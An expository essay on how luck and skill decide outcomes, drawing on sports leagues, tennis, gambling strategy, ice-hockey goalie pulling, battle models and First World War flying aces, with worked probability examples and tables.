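The strongest team finishes first so rarely because the second strongest is nearly as good. In the simulated baseball league, the strongest team is expected to win less than one game more per season than the second strongest, while luck typically moves a team's total by about six games. In the NFL the gaps between teams are wider, but 16 games are too few to show them reliably. In three of the four leagues, the strongest team finishes first in almost the same share of seasons, about three in ten. Ben-Naim and colleagues speculate that this similarity is not a coincidence, since fans may lose interest if the best team wins every year.

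The best team is even less likely to win a knockout tournament. If the weaker team wins each match with probability 0.4, the strongest of 16 teams wins the four matches it needs with probability 0.6⁴, or 13%. The weakest team wins the tournament with probability 0.4⁴, or 2.6%. Each doubling of the field adds one round and so multiplies the weakest team's chance by 0.4. In a league where everyone plays everyone, that chance shrinks exponentially with the number of teams, because the weakest team must be lucky over a whole season instead of in a few matches. Of the 16 teams, the top four do better in a league than in a knockout, and the rest do worse.

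A league is more reliable than a knockout but needs many more games. With 16 teams, a knockout takes 15 games, and a league in which each team hosts every other takes 240. Even 240 games do not ensure that the best team comes first. For that, the total number of games must grow with the cube of the number of teams. Ben-Naim and colleagues propose a compromise in which a short preliminary round removes most of the teams and the survivors play one another many times. The total then grows only with the number of teams raised to the power 1.8.

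### How many chances to score

Football has the highest upset probability of the five sports, partly because so few goals decide a match. Skinner and Freeman (2009), in *Are soccer matches badly designed experiments?*, treat a match as an experiment to find out which team is stronger. They assume that each team scores at random moments but with a steady average rate, and that nobody knows either rate beforehand. Given the final score, they calculate the probability that the losing team had the higher rate, which is 25% after a 1–0 result, 31% after 2–1 and 6% after 3–0. It takes a winning margin of about three or four goals to be 90% confident that the winner was the stronger team, a level of confidence scientists often require. At the latest World Cup they studied, 5 of the 64 matches met that standard.

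Skinner and Freeman estimate that the worse team advances from 27% of knockout matches, including those decided by a penalty shoot-out, which they treat as nearly random. If the best team reaches the last 16, it must get through four such matches to win the cup, and its chance of doing so is 0.73⁴, or 28%.

Skinner and Freeman also tested their model on trios of World Cup teams that had all played one another. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, a weaker team won at least one of the matches. Among 147 trios without a drawn match, 17 formed such a circle. Pure luck would have produced about 37, and their model predicted 23 or 24, give or take 5. World Cup results are far from random, and perhaps a little more reliable than the model implies.

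Sports with more scoring turn the same small edge into a much larger win probability. Suppose the better tennis player wins 55% of points, on serve or not, and each point is independent of the others. A game goes to the first player to win four points with a lead of at least two. The better player wins before the score reaches three points each with probability

0.55⁴ × (1 + 4 × 0.45 + 10 × 0.45²) = 0.442

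where the three terms in brackets cover games in which the opponent wins no points, one point and two points. The score reaches three points each with probability 20 × 0.55³ × 0.45³ = 0.303. From there somebody must get two points ahead, and the better player does so first with probability 0.55² / (0.55² + 0.45²) = 0.599. The total is 0.442 + 0.303 × 0.599, or 62%. The same sort of calculation for sets and matches gives the other tennis figures in the table. The remaining rows assume that the better team scores each goal or basket with probability 55%.

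| Contest | Better side's win probability |
|---|---|
| One point or goal | 55% |
| Football match with 3 goals | 57% |
| Tennis game | 62% |
| Tennis set | 81% |
| Basketball game with 81 baskets | 82% |
| Tennis match, best of three sets | 91% |
| Tennis match, best of five sets | 95% |

Three goals in a match is realistic for football, since World Cup teams averaged 1.43 goals per match. An edge that would barely help a football team makes a tennis player a heavy favourite.

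These figures assume that the better player is equally good every day, but form varies. *Soccer* (2010), a statistical study of football results, suggests that form on the day matters more in contests between individuals, such as tennis, than for a football team. A bad day affects every point in the match. Suppose the tennis player wins 60% of points on good days and 50% on bad days, and the two are equally common. The average is still 55%, but the player now wins only about 75% of best-of-three matches: nearly all of those played on good days and half of those played on bad days. Adding more sets would hardly help, because matches on bad days would still be even.

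The number of scores only partly explains how often the better team wins. An American football game has far fewer scores than a basketball game, yet the better team wins almost as often. Each touchdown usually takes many plays, so the better team may have plenty of chances to use its edge. Team strengths also vary more in the NFL than in baseball or ice hockey.

### The paradox of skill

Luck can matter more in a sport as its players get better. Michael Mauboussin, a writer on investing, popularised this idea as the "paradox of skill". Results depend on the differences in skill between players, so if everyone improves and the weakest improve the most, those differences shrink and luck has a larger effect on who wins.

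The argument rests on an equation for the spread of results in a league. If luck is independent of skill, the variances add:

variance of results = variance due to skill + variance due to luck

The luck term depends mainly on the length of the season. *Post-Season Puzzle* explains that in a league of equal teams, the standard deviation of the share of games won is 0.5/√n after n games. That is 3.9 percentage points for a 162-game baseball season and 12.5 points for a 16-game NFL season.

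If luck has a standard deviation of 5 points over a league's 100-game season and skill has a standard deviation of 12, the variance of results is 12² + 5² = 169, and luck accounts for 25 of that, or 15%. If everybody plays better a generation later, but the standard deviation of skill has fallen to 5 points, the variance is 25 + 25 = 50. Luck now accounts for half of it, although the amount of luck hasn't changed. Even so, any team from the later league might beat every team from the earlier one.

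Luck seems to account for a larger share of the variation in baseball teams' records than it used to. Between 1901 and 2005, according to Ben-Naim and colleagues, the share of games each team won had a standard deviation of 8.4 percentage points, over seasons averaging 155.5 games. Luck alone would have produced a standard deviation of 4.0 points, which is about 23% of the variance. The team strengths that Lopez and colleagues estimated for 2006 to 2016 correspond to a standard deviation of about 4.5 points due to skill. The standard deviation due to luck was 3.9 points, so luck's share of the variance was about 43%. The comparison is rough because the first estimate comes from final standings and the second from betting odds.

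However, narrowing gaps do not prove that players have improved. Ben-Naim and colleagues attribute the NFL's sharp rise in competitiveness to measures such as sharing revenue and letting the weakest teams pick new players first. Gaps can also widen, as they did in English football, which became less competitive over the 60 years to 2005. Ben-Naim and colleagues describe this as the rich getting richer.

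### Leagues of near-equals

Leagues have a commercial reason to keep teams close together. Many economists believe that attendance and television revenue rise when either side could win, and the NFL's measures serve that purpose. Weak teams also drop out of sight in other ways, since a club that loses every week in English football goes down to a lower division. (Wars may involve a similar selection, if a side that expects to be crushed gives in without fighting.)

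The 56% figure for baseball is hard to interpret. Lopez and colleagues measure strength by its effect on the odds, so a narrow spread could mean that the teams are similar or that the games are noisy. One way to tell is to look at the same sport with a wider range of teams.

In the English top division, the team with the better record takes only about 55% of results, counting draws as half. Jerdee and Newman measure skill gaps in steps, where a team one step better than its opponent wins 73% of the time. A typical pair of teams was 1.01 steps apart in the NBA and 1.73 in men's international football. If pure chance settles no games outright, the better of two randomly chosen teams has a median win probability of about 66% in the NBA, close to the 67% from betting odds, and about 76% in international football. The international figure is uncertain because the data contain only about seven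 matches per team, but it suggests that results in English football are close to even mainly because the clubs are so evenly matched.

Lopez and colleagues use the Harlem Globetrotters, a basketball team that plays hundreds of games a year and rarely loses, to illustrate a contest with no inherent randomness. The Globetrotters are weak evidence about competitive sport, because their games are exhibitions staged to entertain.

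Betting odds give the better NBA team, when it plays at home, more than an 84% chance of winning in a quarter of pairings, so any hard ceiling on win probability in basketball must be higher than that. In baseball, a team would need a strength advantage of about 2.9 on the log-odds scale to win 95% of games on neutral ground, but the strongest and weakest teams in a decade of odds were only about 1.0 apart. The odds therefore cannot show whether a baseball team's win probability would keep rising or level off if its advantage were much larger.

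## When does repetition let skill overcome luck?

A team that wins 60% of its games wins a best-of-seven series about 71% of the time. It needs four wins, which may take four, five, six or seven games. The last game must be a win, but the losses can fall anywhere before it, so the chance is

0.6⁴ × (1 + 4 × 0.4 + 10 × 0.4² + 20 × 0.4³) = 0.71

where 4, 10 and 20 are the numbers of orders in which one, two or three losses can occur. A smaller edge takes far longer to show.

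| Games in the series | 55% favourite wins most games | 60% favourite wins most games |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 60% |
| 7 | 61% | 71% |
| 25 | 69% | 85% |
| 101 | 84% | 98% |
| 269 | 95% | over 99.9% |

The square-root law gives nearly the same answer for the last row, about 270 games. A 51% favourite would need almost 6,800 games to be equally sure. In professional sport the league fixes the length of a series, so a favourite can't ask for more games.

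Gamblers often play until one side has lost everything, a problem known as gambler's ruin. Suppose each player starts with ten stakes, each bet moves one stake from the loser to the winner, and the better player wins 55% of bets. Swapping wins and losses turns any sequence of bets in which the better player takes everything into one in which they lose everything. The winning sequence has ten more wins than losses and the swapped sequence has ten more losses than wins, so the winning sequence is (0.55/0.45)¹⁰ ≈ 7.4 times as likely. The better player therefore has odds of 7.4 to 1 of taking everything, or an 88% chance.

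| Stakes each player starts with | Average number of bets | Better player takes everything |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 4 | 60% |
| 5 | 23 | 73% |
| 10 | 76 | 88% |
| 20 | 193 | 98% |

The better player gains from small bets and the weaker player from large ones, so whoever sets the bet size has a large influence on the result.

### Luck that the rounds have in common

All these figures assume that rounds are independent. A shared shock, a chance event that affects many rounds at once, can keep the better side's chances of winning well below certainty however long the series is. Examples include a tennis player's bad day, which affects every point of a match, and a goalkeeper's injury that lasts through a whole playoff series.

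Suppose the better side gains e = 0.1 per round on average, with a standard deviation of 1, and the results of any two rounds have a correlation of ρ = 0.01. The variance of the total after N rounds is N, as it would be for independent rounds, plus ρ for each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs of rounds. So

chance of being ahead ≈ Φ(N × e / √(N + N(N − 1)ρ))

Dividing the top and bottom by N turns this into

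chance of being ahead ≈ Φ(e / √(1/N + (1 − 1/N)ρ))

As N grows, 1/N disappears and the chance approaches Φ(e/√ρ). Here that is Φ(0.1/0.1) = Φ(1), or about 84%.

| Rounds | Independent rounds | Correlation of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 62% | 62% |
| 100 | 84% | 76% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 83% |
| 10,000 | practically 100% | 84% |

One can think of the luck in each round as the sum of two parts. One part is new in every round and averages out. The other is the same in every round and has a standard deviation of 0.1, exactly the size of the edge. About one time in six, this common part is bad enough to cancel the edge, and then playing longer only makes defeat more certain. (The figure of 84% assumes that the shared shock follows a bell curve. A different distribution would change the number but not the existence of a limit.)

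A correlation of 0.01 is very hard to notice, and impossible to detect in a single series, because a shock that shifts every round equally looks just like a larger or smaller edge. A player who has won a thousand rounds in one setting may therefore have much weaker evidence of their superiority than the square-root law suggests.

Greater skill can still raise this limit on what repetition achieves. If the edge doubles to 0.2 per round, the limit rises from 84% to 98%.

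### Chains in which every step must succeed

A team with a 95% chance of winning each game is almost certain to win most of a 20-game series, but it has only a 36% chance of winning all 20 games (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). Knockout tournaments eliminate a team after one loss, which is why the strongest team so often fails to win them.

Small improvements in skill still matter a great deal. In a chain of twenty steps, raising the success rate of each step from 95% to 99% raises the chance of completing the chain from 36% to 82%, and raising it to 99.9% brings that chance to 98%. But if irreducible uncertainty spoils one step in a hundred, no amount of skill can raise the chance of completing the chain above 82%.

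The best remedy is usually a second attempt. If each step allows one retry and the two attempts fail independently, a step fails only 0.05² = 0.25% of the time, and the whole chain succeeds 95% of the time. The side must notice the first failure and still be able to try again. Shared shocks matter here too, since whatever spoiled the first attempt may also spoil the second. A side that plans its own chain can often shorten it or build in retries, while a team in a knockout has to accept the organiser's rules.

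### A loss that ends the game

Repetition works against even a very strong player if one loss is fatal. Someone with a 99% chance of surviving each round has only a 37% chance of surviving a hundred rounds.

Average winnings can hide this danger. Suppose a gambler wins 60% of bets at even odds and stakes everything each time. Average wealth grows by 20% per bet and reaches 6.2 times the starting sum after ten bets. But the gambler has nothing left in 99.4% of cases, and the average comes entirely from the 0.6% in which the gambler wins all ten bets and has 1,024 times the starting sum.

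A better player can also go broke by starting with too little. Suppose the 55% player faces an opponent who can never run out of money, and let r be the chance that the player at some point falls one stake below the present level. Either the player loses the next bet, or wins it and must then fall by two stakes, so

r = 0.45 + 0.55 × r²

The probability that the player ever falls by one stake is r = 0.45/0.55, or 0.82. To lose n stakes the player must fall by one stake n times, which happens with probability 0.82ⁿ. A player with three stakes goes broke 55% of the time despite having the edge on every bet, while a player with ten goes broke only 13% of the time. Most of the danger comes early, before the player has built up a reserve.

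### Fewer and larger bets

A weaker player should prefer fewer rounds, because luck averages out over many. Schweinsberg (2018), in *Improving on bold play when the gambler is restricted*, describes a classic result by Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage about a gambler who wants to reach a fixed sum and wins each even-money bet with a probability below one half. The best strategy, which they called bold play, is to stake everything each time, or just enough to reach the target if that is less.

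Suppose a gambler who wins 45% of bets has 5 chips and wants 20. Bold play means staking all 5 and then, after a win, all 10, which succeeds with probability 0.45², or 20%. Betting one chip at a time succeeds only 3% of the time. The gambler loses a tenth of each stake on average, and stakes about 44 chips in total when betting one at a time, compared with about 9.5 under bold play.

A casino can prevent bold play by limiting the size of bets. Schweinsberg cites a proof that if the limit is the target divided by a whole number, such as a third or a tenth, the gambler should bet as much as the limit allows. So a gambler who wins 45% of bets, starts with half the target and may bet at most a twentieth of the target has at most a 12% chance of reaching it. With no limit, the gambler would stake everything at once and have a 45% chance. Schweinsberg himself shows that when the limit is an irrational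 fraction of the target, betting slightly less than the maximum is sometimes better, because it can leave the gambler with a sum from which fewer wins are needed.

In no-limit poker, either player may bet all their chips at any time, so the weaker player can try to settle the match on one hand. The better player, however, can fold and wait for good cards. In backgammon, the doubling cube gives the weaker player a similar option.

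### Riskier shots and a slower game

Brian Skinner (2011), in *Scoring Strategies for the Underdog*, works out how much an underdog in basketball should sacrifice for the sake of a less predictable score. A shot worth v points that succeeds with probability p adds v × p to a team's average score and v² × p × (1 − p) to its variance. If a team makes half its two-point shots and a third of its three-point shots, both kinds average one point, but the variance is twice as large for threes. The win probability is approximately Φ(Z), where

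Z = (own average score − opponent's average score) / √(own variance + opponent's variance)

An underdog's Z is negative, so extra variance brings it closer to zero and raises the chance of winning.

If the opponent makes 55% of its two-point shots and each side takes 100 shots, the underdog wins about 24% of the time by shooting twos and 28% by shooting threes. That comparison assumes that the underdog's twos and threes earn the same number of points per shot on average. In Skinner's more realistic example, the underdog makes just 30% of its threes, and shooting only threes from the start would cut its chances of winning to about 12%.

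Three-point shots become the better choice only when the team is behind by more than 0.39 points for each possession it has left. (A possession is a spell with the ball, which here always ends in a shot.) Even then, the gain may be small. For a team ten points behind with 20 possessions left, switching to threes raises the chance of winning only from 2.9% to 3.3%.

Riskier plays can improve a team's chances when it is more desperate. Suppose an American football team needs 50 yards in five plays. If it throws a 50-yard pass that succeeds 2% of the time on each play, it has a 9.6% chance of gaining the distance. If it throws 10-yard passes that succeed a quarter of the time, all five must work, which happens about 0.1% of the time. A run that gains 3 yards nine times in ten has the highest average gain of the three plays, but five runs can gain at most 15 yards.

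An underdog can also slow the game down, so that the better team has fewer possessions in which to use its edge. In Skinner's example, both teams normally take 16 seconds per possession, but the underdog could use the full 24 seconds the league allows whenever it has the ball. In a 48-minute game, this would cut each side's possessions from 90 to 72 and raise the underdog's chance of winning from about 25% to 27%. The gain would disappear if slower play reduced the underdog's shooting success from 50% to 49.4%.

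Skinner calculated his results for simplified teams and assumed that the defence doesn't adapt. He notes that shots usually become less effective as a team uses them more, which favours mixing shot types. In one example that includes this effect, a team should take about 21% of its shots as threes over the long run, and more only when it is far behind with little time left.

### Pulling the goalkeeper

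Ice hockey offers much better evidence on late gambles. A coach whose team is behind may replace the goalkeeper with a sixth attacker, which makes it easier for both teams to score. *Pulling the Goalie* (Asness and Brown, 2018) estimated the size of this effect from the NHL's 2015–16 season. With both goalkeepers in place, each team has a 0.65% chance of scoring in a given ten-second interval. When one team removes its goalkeeper, its own chance rises to 1.97% and its opponent's to 4.30%.

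The gamble therefore loses goals on average, but a team trailing by one goal is little worse off losing by two. If three minutes remain, which is 18 intervals, and the goalkeeper is gone, somebody scores in that time with probability 1 − 0.9373¹⁸, or 69%. The trailing team scores 31% of those goals, so its chance of scoring the next goal before time runs out is about 22%, compared with about 10% if the goalkeeper stays in place.

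Asness and Brown worked backwards from the end of the game in ten-second steps, choosing the better option at each one. They found that a team one goal behind should remove its goalkeeper with 6 minutes 10 seconds left, and a team two goals behind with 13 minutes left. Teams usually waited until the last minute or so. The advice does not depend much on the exact scoring rates. If the team with six attackers scored 25% less often than they estimated, the best time would still be about four minutes from the end.

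A team following their rule would gain about 0.05 points per game over one that never removes its goalkeeper. That is about 4 points over an 82-game season, or the value of two wins. They guess that the worst teams would gain about twice as much as the best, because bad teams are behind more often. Any losing team can use the tactic, so it helps the weaker side only on average.

The gain is smaller when compared with what coaches already do. Beaudoin and Swartz, in *Strategies for Pulling the Goalie in Hockey*, used records from the 2007–08 season to build a simulator that included penalties and home advantage. In the simulations, a visiting team one goal behind with three minutes left earned an average of 0.253 points by removing its goalkeeper at once and 0.205 by following coaches' usual practice. More aggressive strategies were worth 1 to 1.5 points a season to an average team, which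 earned about 84.

Coaches have since moved towards this advice. The Spokesman-Review's *Here's why the Kraken and other NHL teams are pulling goalies earlier* (2022) reports the analyst Meghan Hall's figures for teams that removed their goalkeeper. Between 2013–14 and the season to March 2021, the average time left when they did so rose from 73 to 97 seconds, and the share of one-goal deficits they erased rose from 13.5% to 18.1%. Asness and Brown's scoring rates imply that teams would erase about 12% of these deficits with 73 seconds left and 15% with 97, so the change in timing may explain roughly three percentage points of the 4.6-point rise.

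Urban Affairs' *Is it Time for NHL Coaches to Stop Pulling Their Goalies?* is sceptical of the tactic, based on 70 games involving the Edmonton Oilers. Only four of the teams that removed their goalkeeper scored a tying goal, and in 36 games the leading team scored into the empty net. But the trailing teams scored 9 goals in about 98 minutes with an empty net, and would have scored about 4 at the normal rate with the goalkeeper in. They also conceded 37, well above the 25 or so that Asness and Brown's rates predict, so removing the goalkeeper may be riskier than their model assumes. Even at the rates in the Oilers games, a team one goal down with three minutes left would score next about 15% of the time if it removed its goalkeeper, compared with 10% if it didn't.

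Empty-net goals have become much more common as a result. According to Daily Faceoff's *The rise of empty net goals is changing the NHL*, they made up 2.4% of all goals in 2005–06 and 7.0% in the first quarter of the 2024–25 season. Goals with an extra attacker have also become more common. *Multigoal comebacks, 6-on-5 scoring on rise this season*, an article on the league's website, counts 60 six-on-five goals in the opening weeks of a season. Since the league began tracking ice time in 2009–10, only 2024–25 had more by that stage, with 61.

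Beaudoin and Swartz point out that no team would gain an advantage if every team adopted the better strategy. This is true of the standings, but leads in individual games would be less safe. Since the better team is usually ahead, it should win slightly less often.

Coaches have reasons other than winning to be cautious. Beaudoin and Swartz note that fans and journalists judge a decision by its result, and Skinner suggests that an embarrassing defeat could get a coach fired. A weaker team may therefore pass up some of its best chances.

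### How the stronger side can respond

The better player benefits from splitting the stake into small bets instead of playing boldly. Schweinsberg cites a proof by Ross that a gambler who wins more than half of all even-money bets has the best chance of reaching a target by always betting the smallest amount allowed. *New inequalities for probability functions in the two-person red-and-black game* (2018) studies a game in which the win probability depends on the size of both players' bets. Under certain conditions, it is a Nash equilibrium for one player to bet boldly and the other to bet as little as possible.

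Spreading the rounds over several settings reduces the effect of a shared shock, but splitting the stake within one setting does not. Suppose the player in the earlier example, with an edge of 0.1 and a correlation of 0.01, divides the rounds equally among four settings whose shocks are unrelated. The variance of the common part falls to a quarter, which halves its standard deviation and raises the limit on the chance of being ahead from Φ(1) to Φ(2), or from 84% to 98%.

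A side that is ahead can also improve its chance of winning by making the score more predictable, even if this lowers its average margin. In basketball, this can mean deliberately fouling an opponent, who then takes two free throws worth one point each instead of a shot worth two. Skinner considers a leading team that makes 55% of its two-point shots against a team that makes 50% of its two-point shots and 55% of its free throws. Fouling raises the opponent's average from 1 point to 1.1 per possession but halves the variance. If the leader is six points ahead and each side has five possessions left, fouling every time reduces its chance of losing from 2.3% to 1.4%, counting a tie as half a loss. With a small lead or a lot of time remaining, the extra points outweigh the lower variance and fouling is a mistake.

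Running down the clock would serve the same purpose, but *Scoring dynamics across professional team sports* (2013) found that scoring speeds up at the end of games in American football, basketball and ice hockey, and took this as a sign that leading teams rarely stall. In ice hockey the scoring rate rises to more than three times its average, possibly because trailing teams remove their goalkeepers.

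HockeyBuzz's *Playing to Win or Playing Not to Lose?* (2026) tested whether caution works in practice, using 2,567 NHL games from two seasons. It measured caution by how much each team cut the playing time of its three top-scoring forwards when it was ahead. The most cautious third of teams lost 24.4% of the one- or two-goal leads they held in the final period, and the least cautious third lost 30.9%. A lead counted as lost if the team was tied or behind at the end of normal time. Good teams can rest their stars more easily because they have better substitutes, but among teams of similar strength, the more cautious still lost fewer leads (25.2% against 29.5%).

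This is weak evidence that lowering variance protects a lead. The cautious teams also scored a larger share of the goals while they were ahead, 54.4% against 51.5%, so their substitutes may have played better than the other teams' stars in those minutes. Teams were also not very consistent from one season to the next, which makes it harder to attribute the difference to a deliberate strategy.

Choosing weaker opponents can be more effective than any of these tactics, because the number of rounds needed falls with the square of the edge. If the poker player from the earlier example moved to a table where their edge was 10 big blinds per 100 hands instead of 5, their chance of being ahead after 10,000 hands would rise from 69% to 84%. Reaching 84% at the old table would take 40,000 hands. Players of online cash games can choose their tables, but their opponents can also leave.

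In sport the schedule determines the opponents, but a strong team can earn an extra home game. With the home and away win rates of a typical NBA pairing, the better team wins a best-of-seven series about 85% of the time if it hosts four of the games and 80% if it hosts three. The league gives the extra home game to the team with the better record over the 82-game regular season, so luck is slightly less likely to decide the series against a team that has already shown its strength.

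## How noisy are battles and wars?

Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian general who wrote *On War*, thought a game of cards was the human activity most like war. He used the word "friction" for the small mishaps, such as bad weather, late orders and tired troops, that make simple plans hard to carry out. Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, quotes the remark about cards but notes that a dealer shuffles before each hand, whereas a country enters every dispute with much the same population, economy and army as the year before. If those things settled wars, anyone could predict the winner.

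Forecasts based on troop numbers and resources often do little better than guessing. These counts leave out something important, but it could be skill as easily as luck.

### Forecasts from numbers

Political scientist Stephen Biddle's *Military Power* (2004) sorts theories of victory into three groups, according to the Dupuy Institute's *Are There Only Three Ways of Assessing Military Power?* (2016). The first group explains victory by having more troops, people, production or money, the second by better technology, and the third by better force employment, meaning the doctrine and tactics an army uses.

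Biddle argued that nobody had proved any of these theories. The Dupuy Institute adds that nobody has found good evidence for the rule of thumb that an attacker needs three times the defender's strength, or for Frederick Lanchester's equations, which date from the First World War. Biddle puts most weight on force employment, but concedes that forecasts based on it have a poor record too.

Lanchester's equations show what a theory of battle without luck looks like. If every soldier can fire at any enemy, each side loses soldiers at a rate proportional to the size of the other:

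dx/dt = −κy and dy/dt = −φx

Lanchester's square law describes battles in which soldiers can concentrate their fire. Let x and y be the numbers still fighting on each side, and φ and κ the effectiveness of a soldier on the first and second sides. Then φx² − κy² stays the same throughout the battle, so the first side wins if φx² is larger than κy². With equally effective soldiers, an army of 1,000 destroys an army of 500 and has √(1,000² − 500²) ≈ 866 left. To hold off twice its number, an army needs soldiers four times as effective, or only twice as effective if soldiers cannot concentrate their fire and Lanchester's linear law applies. When the larger army loses a real battle, the cause may be luck or an unmeasured difference between φ and κ.

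The Wilson Quarterly (2010) reports that in empirical studies, material resources predict victory in battle no better than a coin toss. It describes research by the political scientist Michael Beckley on 381 battles fought since 1900, in which the best single predictor of the winner was a country's income per head. Richer countries presumably have better-educated soldiers and better-maintained equipment, which troop counts don't measure.

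Disputes between countries are also hard to forecast. Political scientists usually measure relative power by the capability ratio, which compares two countries' material resources, such as population, industry and military spending. In *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, Carroll and Kenkel (2019) found that this ratio was barely better than random guessing at predicting the outcomes of militarised disputes, in which one state threatens or uses force against another. They used machine learning to build a new score from the same data, and it improved on guessing by about ten times as much. Part of what had looked like noise therefore came from a crude formula. But because the ratio's improvement over guessing was so small, the new score can still leave much of the outcome unexplained.

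### Estimating r from battles

Hwang's *Three Essays on Conflict and Cooperation* (2009) estimated the decisiveness parameter r of the ratio form from two sets of battles. The first records the number of men on each side in 315 battles in seventeenth-century Europe. The second has 188 observations from the Second World War, with ratios of combat power published by Trevor Dupuy, a retired American colonel who collected data on battles since 1600. Combat power is an estimate of fighting strength, not a headcount. In both cases the formula allowed some armies to be better than others.

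The estimate of r was 0.70 for the seventeenth century and 3.42 for the Second World War. The table shows what these imply for two armies that are otherwise equal.

| Strength ratio | Stronger side wins, 17th century | Stronger side wins, Second World War |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 to 1 | 52% | 58% |
| 1.5 to 1 | 57% | 80% |
| 2 to 1 | 62% | 91% |
| 3 to 1 | 68% | 98% |
| 10 to 1 | 83% | 99.96% |

The formula identified the winner of 67.6% of the seventeenth-century battles and 84.0% of those from the Second World War, compared with 50% for random guessing. Both figures are probably a little high, because Hwang tested the formula on the same battles used to fit it. Dupuy also published his ratios in 1987, when he knew who had won, so they may fit the results better than estimates made before the battles.

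For the seventeenth century, Hwang could also compare the ratio form with the difference form. When both are fitted to the battles, the actual results are about 300,000 times as probable under the ratio form as under the difference form. A more general formula that includes both comes out close to the ratio form when fitted, but it has a ceiling. Against an army of average size, about 21,000 men, its win probability levels off at about 99.5%. This formula fits the results hardly better than the ratio form, which has no ceiling, so the battles do not show whether a ceiling exists.

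### Skill that nobody counted

Weapons and tactics changed greatly between the two periods, which may explain some of the gap between 0.70 and 3.42. But strength is also measured differently in the two sets of battles, and a poorer measure makes a contest look noisier.

Suppose that battles involved no luck at all, and the side with the larger product of numbers and quality always won. Quality here means everything about a side except its size, including training, command, force employment and position. The first side, with x soldiers of quality q₁, then beats the second, with y soldiers of quality q₂, whenever

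ln(q₂/q₁) < ln(x/y)

A researcher who knew only the army sizes, x and y, would see the larger army lose some of the time. If ln(q₂/q₁) follows a logistic distribution with spread proportional to 1/r, the results would fit the ratio form exactly, and the researcher might conclude that war was largely a matter of luck.

If quality alone explained Hwang's results, then on the assumptions above one side's quality would have to be at least 3^(1/r) times the other's in half of all battles. That factor is 1.4 for the Second World War, which differences in training and leadership could easily produce, but 4.8 for the seventeenth century. Hwang had already allowed for each army's average quality, so gaps that large would have to come from the commander, the ground, the state of the troops that day and mistakes in the recorded numbers. Luck probably accounts for part of these gaps.

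Unlike luck, unmeasured skill lasts from one battle to the next. According to Hwang, Dupuy examined 81 engagements between Allied and German forces in 1943 and 1944 and concluded that the Germans consistently fought more efficiently. A forecaster who looked only at troop numbers would have mistaken this advantage for noise.

Governments also misjudge how wars will go. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, many Western officials expected Kyiv to fall within days. It held, and analysts later blamed the error mostly on forecasters overrating Russian planning and supply and underrating the Ukrainians' will to fight.

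Leaders who start wars should know more about their chances than outside observers, but they can misjudge them too. Lindley and Schildkraut propose measuring this by how often states lose the wars they start. If these states intend to win, their defeats tend to indicate miscalculation. A single defeat may be bad luck, but a state that judged its chances correctly, and attacked only when they were better than even, would win more than half the wars it started on average, however noisy war is. The measure is imperfect because some wars end in a draw and some leaders may knowingly accept poor odds when they have a lot to gain.

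### Were the flying aces good or lucky?

A long run of victories does not prove skill, because a few people will have one by chance if enough people try. Simkin and Roychowdhury, in *Theory of aces*, retell a conversation from the project that built the first atomic bomb. The physicist Enrico Fermi asked General Leslie Groves what made a general great, and Groves said winning five battles in a row, which about three generals in a hundred managed. Fermi pointed out that if every battle were a coin flip, one general in 32, or about three in a hundred, would do so.

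Simkin and Roychowdhury applied this reasoning to First World War fighter pilots, who were called aces if they had at least five victories. Manfred von Richthofen, the German ace known as the Red Baron, had 80. If each fight had been a coin flip, the odds against winning 80 in a row would have been about 10²⁴ to 1.

German pilots won far more recorded fights than they lost. In the lists that Simkin and Roychowdhury used, which cover all 2,894 German fighter pilots, the pilots had 6,759 credited victories, and only 810 were killed or captured. One reason is that they often attacked less well-armed aircraft. They also fought mostly over their own side of the front, where a pilot who was forced down could return to his unit. The official count also included some victories that several pilots had shared.

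On these figures, the average pilot lost 10.7% of recorded fights, meaning those that ended in a credited victory or in the pilot's death or capture. An average pilot's chance of winning 80 straight is 0.893⁸⁰, or about 1 in 8,500. Even if all 2,894 pilots had been equally good, there would have been a 29% chance that at least one would reach 80.

Some pilots were better than others, as the next table shows. It groups the fights by how many victories the pilot already had, so a pilot's first fight is the one before any victory.

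| Recorded fight | Share of pilots defeated |
|---|---|
| 1st | 25% |
| 2nd | 14% |
| 3rd | 10% |
| 4th and 5th | 6% |
| 6th to 10th | 4% |
| 11th to 20th | 3% |
| 21st to 30th | 3% |

Simkin and Roychowdhury say that the average defeat rate fell with experience both because weaker pilots died early and because pilots learned, and that these effects cannot be separated using the data. They assumed that each pilot had a fixed defeat rate and searched for the distribution of rates that best explained the records, favouring smooth distributions over irregular ones. They then estimated each pilot's rate from that distribution and his own record. Richthofen's most likely rate was 2.5%, which they conclude probably put him in about the top 27% of pilots by skill. They also conclude that the top aces owed their scores mostly to luck.

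The conclusion about Richthofen's rank depends on treating skill as the ability to avoid defeat. At a defeat rate of 2.5%, a pilot has a 13% chance of winning 80 fights in a row. If 27% of the pilots were at least that good and had all kept fighting until they lost, about a hundred of them would have reached 80, but only Richthofen did. Many pilots joined late in the war, and some did not look for fights, but finding the enemy, getting into position and shooting accurately also take skill. Two pilots can have the same defeat rate even if one brings down ten aircraft a month and the other brings down one. Victories per month or per flight would be a better measure of these skills.

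When two German pilots claimed the same aircraft, the one with the higher rank or score sometimes got the credit, so early victories could lead to more credited victories later. Simkin and Roychowdhury found no evidence that this was common.

Simkin and Roychowdhury argue that if pilots improved with experience, the differences in their innate ability were smaller than estimated, so Richthofen was even less exceptional. But experience is also a form of skill. Pilots in their first recorded fight had odds of winning of about 3 to 1, and those who had already won ten had odds of about 30 to 1. Luck may have decided which of several similarly skilled veterans became famous, but it does not explain why veterans won so much more reliably than novices.

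### Why the wars that happen are hard to call

Wars are also a biased sample of conflicts. Two sides that agree on who would win have a good reason to settle, because fighting is expensive.

Gartzke explains this with an example from James Fearon, a political scientist. Two states dispute a prize worth $100. Each has a 50% chance of winning a war, and a war would cost each of them $20. Fighting is therefore worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each state on average, so both would do better with any split that gives each more than $30. If they knew everything about each other, they would agree on such a split.

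To explain war, Fearon therefore looks for something that one side doesn't know and the other has reason to hide or bluff about, such as how much a war would cost it. Both sides' offers already take into account what they both know. Gartzke therefore argues that when one of two similar crises becomes a war and the other ends peacefully, the difference is due to something the states could not foresee. Statisticians call the part of an outcome that their variables do not explain the error term, hence the title of Gartzke's paper. The argument is about whether a war starts, and it does not imply that the winner is random.

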